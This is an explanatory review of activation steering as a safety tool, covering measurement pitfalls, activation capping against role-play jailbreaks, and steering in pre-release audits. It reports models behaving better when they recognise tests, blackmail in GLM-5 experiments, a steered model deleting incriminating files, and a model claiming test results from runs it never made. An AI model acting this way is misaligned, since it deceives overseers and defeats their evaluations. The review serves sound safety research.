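The excluded OLMo curve shows how a breakdown can produce a misleading number. In the agent setting, the response rose to 0.995 at strength 30, almost the full effect. But Pinto calculated the response only from coherent answers, which made up 23% of the total at that strength. At strength 43, the response fell to −0.005, and just 2 of 200 answers were coherent.

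The fitted curve therefore sloped downwards and had its midpoint at 37.1, between those two strengths. Pinto found that the measured response first crossed one half 3.6 units earlier in the agent than in chat, even though the fitted midpoint made it look as if the agent needed more than twice the chat strength.

The apparent reversal is based on two answers. Pinto excluded the curve even though it had the largest upward shift in the study and would have strengthened the case that shifts go in both directions.

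### Why a ratio at one strength misleads

A simpler way to measure transfer is to divide the effect in the agent by the effect in chat at a single strength. Pinto's earlier work did this and treated the ratio as a fixed property of each model. In the made-up example below, the full effect is the same in both settings, but reaching half of it takes a strength of 10 in chat and 6 in the agent.

| Steering strength | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
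|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in chat | 1% | 11% | 50% | 84% | 94% |
| Effect in the agent | 6% | 50% | 89% | 98% | 99% |
| Agent ÷ chat | 7.3 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The ratio could be anywhere between about 1 and 7, depending on the strength. At high strengths both curves are nearly flat, so the ratio approaches 1 and no longer shows the shift.

Real curves can also cross. In all five combinations that Pinto scored, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For Llama, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. Llama's ratio was 1.00 at strength 9, and the ratio for inducing refusals in Qwen2.5-7B was 1.04 at strength 53. Someone who saw only these two numbers would conclude that little had changed in either model, even though the models' midpoints had moved in opposite directions.

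Choosing the strength after seeing the results can also make an edit look more effective than it is. Pinto cites a study by Agarwal (2026) in which one method had a win rate of 71% when the researcher used the best strength for each pair, but an average effect of −0.004 at a fixed strength. Pinto warns that picking the best of several noisy results inflates the win rate. An operator who uses one strength for all prompts should expect something closer to the fixed-strength result.

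### Incoherent answers can look safe

If a safety test counts only harmful answers, a model that writes only gibberish gets a perfect score. Suppose 20% of a model's readable answers are harmful, and a stronger edit leaves that share unchanged but cuts the share of readable answers from 95% to 5%. The overall rate of harmful answers then falls from 19% to 1% only because fewer answers are readable. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* warns that a low rate of harmful answers at high strength can reflect broken text rather than restored safety.

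Agents have the same problem. An agent that can no longer call tools can't delete a file, so it passes any test that checks whether it deleted files. Yap's agent stopped calling tools altogether at the highest strength of the autonomy vector.

Leaving out the broken answers doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the few that remain may be unusual, as in the OLMo case. It's better to report what share of answers are harmful, what share are safe and useful, and what share are unusable. An edit has made the model safer only if harmful answers become safe and useful ones, including sensible refusals.

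### Keeping a model in character

Laboratories have studied steering partly as a way to control a model's character. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy, hallucination or harmfulness. *VSPO* (2026) describes using them to monitor shifts in a model's personality and to change its traits during or after training.

A judge's rating of a trait may not match what the model does. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) therefore also records the model's choices in economic games, such as how much money it shares. A safety control needs this kind of check, because an agent might sound more cooperative without acting that way.

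In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) worked with researchers at Anthropic to develop a more cautious kind of edit. They had three models play 275 roles, then subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the models' normal assistant behaviour. The difference is a direction that points from other characters towards the assistant. In long conversations about users' emotional problems or the nature of AI, the models drifted away from the assistant along this direction. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

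To stop this drift, the researchers use "activation capping":

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the unit vector along the axis, h·v is the activation's position along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Like target projection, capping edits only activations below a limit, but it moves them no further than the limit.

Lu and colleagues set the limit, τ, at the 25th percentile of positions across 912,000 responses, close to the normal assistant's average position. They capped activations in 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that used a role to get around the model's training. The models showed no overall loss on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

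This is one of the more promising results for safety, because the edit is usually small and has a built-in limit. But these attacks originally succeeded 65% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction still leaves a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. An attacker with a 26% chance on each independent attempt would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The researchers also compared layers and caps on the same kinds of test they used for the reported results, so the edit may do somewhat worse on new attacks.

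The axis is also an imperfect measure of danger. In Qwen, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. An attack that leaves the model in its assistant character might not trigger the cap.

Llama and Gemma failed in a different way when ordinary steering pushed them strongly away from the assistant. They took on a mystical, theatrical style that a simple fluency check could miss.

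### Steering in pre-release audits

Laboratories also use steering to test models before release. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so auditors try to suppress that recognition and check whether its behaviour gets worse. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in 2025, researchers steered against ten SAE features and four difference vectors related to tests, fiction or simulation, at every token.

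One evaluation gave the model 100 scenarios in which it could misbehave. Without steering, the model's outputs mentioned that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time, and it never took a misaligned action. Every steering vector made these mentions less frequent. Some vectors also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to as much as 8% to 9%, though most gave rates between 0% and 5%. For comparison, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering.

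The rate of misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent on 50 research sabotage prompts but stayed at zero on prompts about financial crimes. The researchers conclude that the model's good behaviour depends only partly on recognising tests.

How to choose an edit's strength is also largely unsettled. In the audit, Anthropic tuned strengths "ad hoc", looking for the largest effect without significant damage to the text, and used a classifier to remove garbled transcripts. Multi-turn audits needed a weaker edit than single-turn tests. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without its usual reasoning. Anthropic suggests the edit may simply have damaged the model's ability to reason, and calls for more systematic ways to set strengths and detect such damage.

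To check that the effects were specific, the researchers also steered along ten random SAE features. These reduced talk of tests by a smaller amount and caused no misaligned actions. This comparison is useful evidence for the SAE results because all the SAE vectors had the same length. It is weaker evidence for the results from the four difference vectors, whose lengths varied.

Later work suggests that such controls need care. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary credited to Smith, reports that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated this kind of experiment on the open model GLM-5. A vector for placing a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered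 towards the top shelf it mentioned being in a test and did not blackmail anyone. The effects did not always grow steadily with steering strength.

Random vectors can also change a model's behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random vector lowered a measure of social events in generated text by 6.6 percentage points at strength 16 and 7.8 at strength 32, though the intended vector had a much larger effect in both directions. Auditors therefore need to compare the intended vector with many random vectors of the same length and check whether its effect stands out from all of theirs.

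### Does the method find what it is looking for?

One way to validate these audits is to run them on a model trained to behave differently in evaluations than in deployment. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model that learned to write Python type hints during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering made it behave as if it were deployed, even during an evaluation. This shows the method can work, though a behaviour learned through special training may be easier to suppress than one that arises naturally.

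Prompting can work better than activation steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that outputs a marker when it treats a prompt as an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker rate close to zero on every dataset, while steering vectors lowered it less. Auditors should therefore try both, especially since a prompt can't push activations as far outside their normal range as a strong vector can.

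Suppressing test awareness doesn't have a consistent effect across models. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that test awareness changed models' compliance with harmful requests and use of stereotypes, but the size and direction of the effect varied.

Anthropic continued these experiments with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarises the system card, reports that steering against awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with this steering, the model was less misaligned than two earlier models without steering. hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability* reports that vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions, while those for negative emotions reduced them. An operator who tried to make an agent safer by making it more cheerful could therefore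 make it less safe.

Auditors can also read activations without changing them. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, researchers used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes an activation in words. In one coding session, the model wrote that a strategy had won in its test runs, although it had run nothing. In the tool's description of the activations, the result was described as fabricated. The card's section on model internals reports no steering. Reading activations can't cause breakdown, but the descriptions can be wrong, so steering is still useful for testing whether a representation affects behaviour.

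### A hidden safeguard in a released model

In June 2026, Anthropic planned to use steering as a safeguard in Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original system card, which described new interventions that would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. The methods included steering vectors and changes to the prompt, and users would not know when they were active. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours, after a strong negative reaction. Flagged requests now go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

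This plan required less precision than most safety uses because it aimed to make answers less useful. But if the system flagged a legitimate request by mistake, the user would have received a worse answer without knowing why. The visible switch can also make mistakes, but users can notice and report them. Any steering safeguard's side effects are harder to find when the people affected don't know it exists.

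### When edits are worth using

Activation edits have practical advantages. Adding a vector takes very little computation, and removing it restores the original model exactly. Operators can test an edit at many strengths without retraining, and can apply it only when a monitor detects a problem. In audits, an edit can be useful even if it works on only some prompts, because it may reveal a few serious failures that ordinary tests missed, which developers can then investigate by other means.

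A search that finds no problems is much weaker evidence than one that finds some. If steering a model away from test awareness produces no misbehaviour, the model may be safe, but the vector may also have missed the relevant representation or been too weak.

An edit has to succeed far more often when it is the only safeguard in a deployed model, and its side effects can include the harms it is meant to prevent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites work by Xiong and colleagues (2026), who found that vectors for harmless purposes, such as enforcing JSON output, made jailbreaks more successful. Edits can also reduce capability, and an agent that reasons badly can cause harm without bad intent. Choosing a strength for each token can reduce unnecessary editing, but the operator still has to identify correctly which tokens need it.

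Future models may also respond differently to activation edits. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* compares steering to a drug whose effects a person can notice and resist, and suggests that models may learn to do the same. This is speculation, but Finlayson and colleagues found that later layers can already move unusual activations back towards ordinary ones. A steering strength that worked on one version of a model therefore needs to be retested on the next.

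Combining an activation edit with other safeguards reduces the harm when the edit fails. Suppose capping lets through 30% of attacks and a separate output filter misses 10%. If their failures are independent, only 3% of attacks get past both. If every attack the filter misses also gets past the cap, the figure rises to 10%, and the cap adds no protection beyond the filter's. Operators can find the actual rate only by testing the two together.
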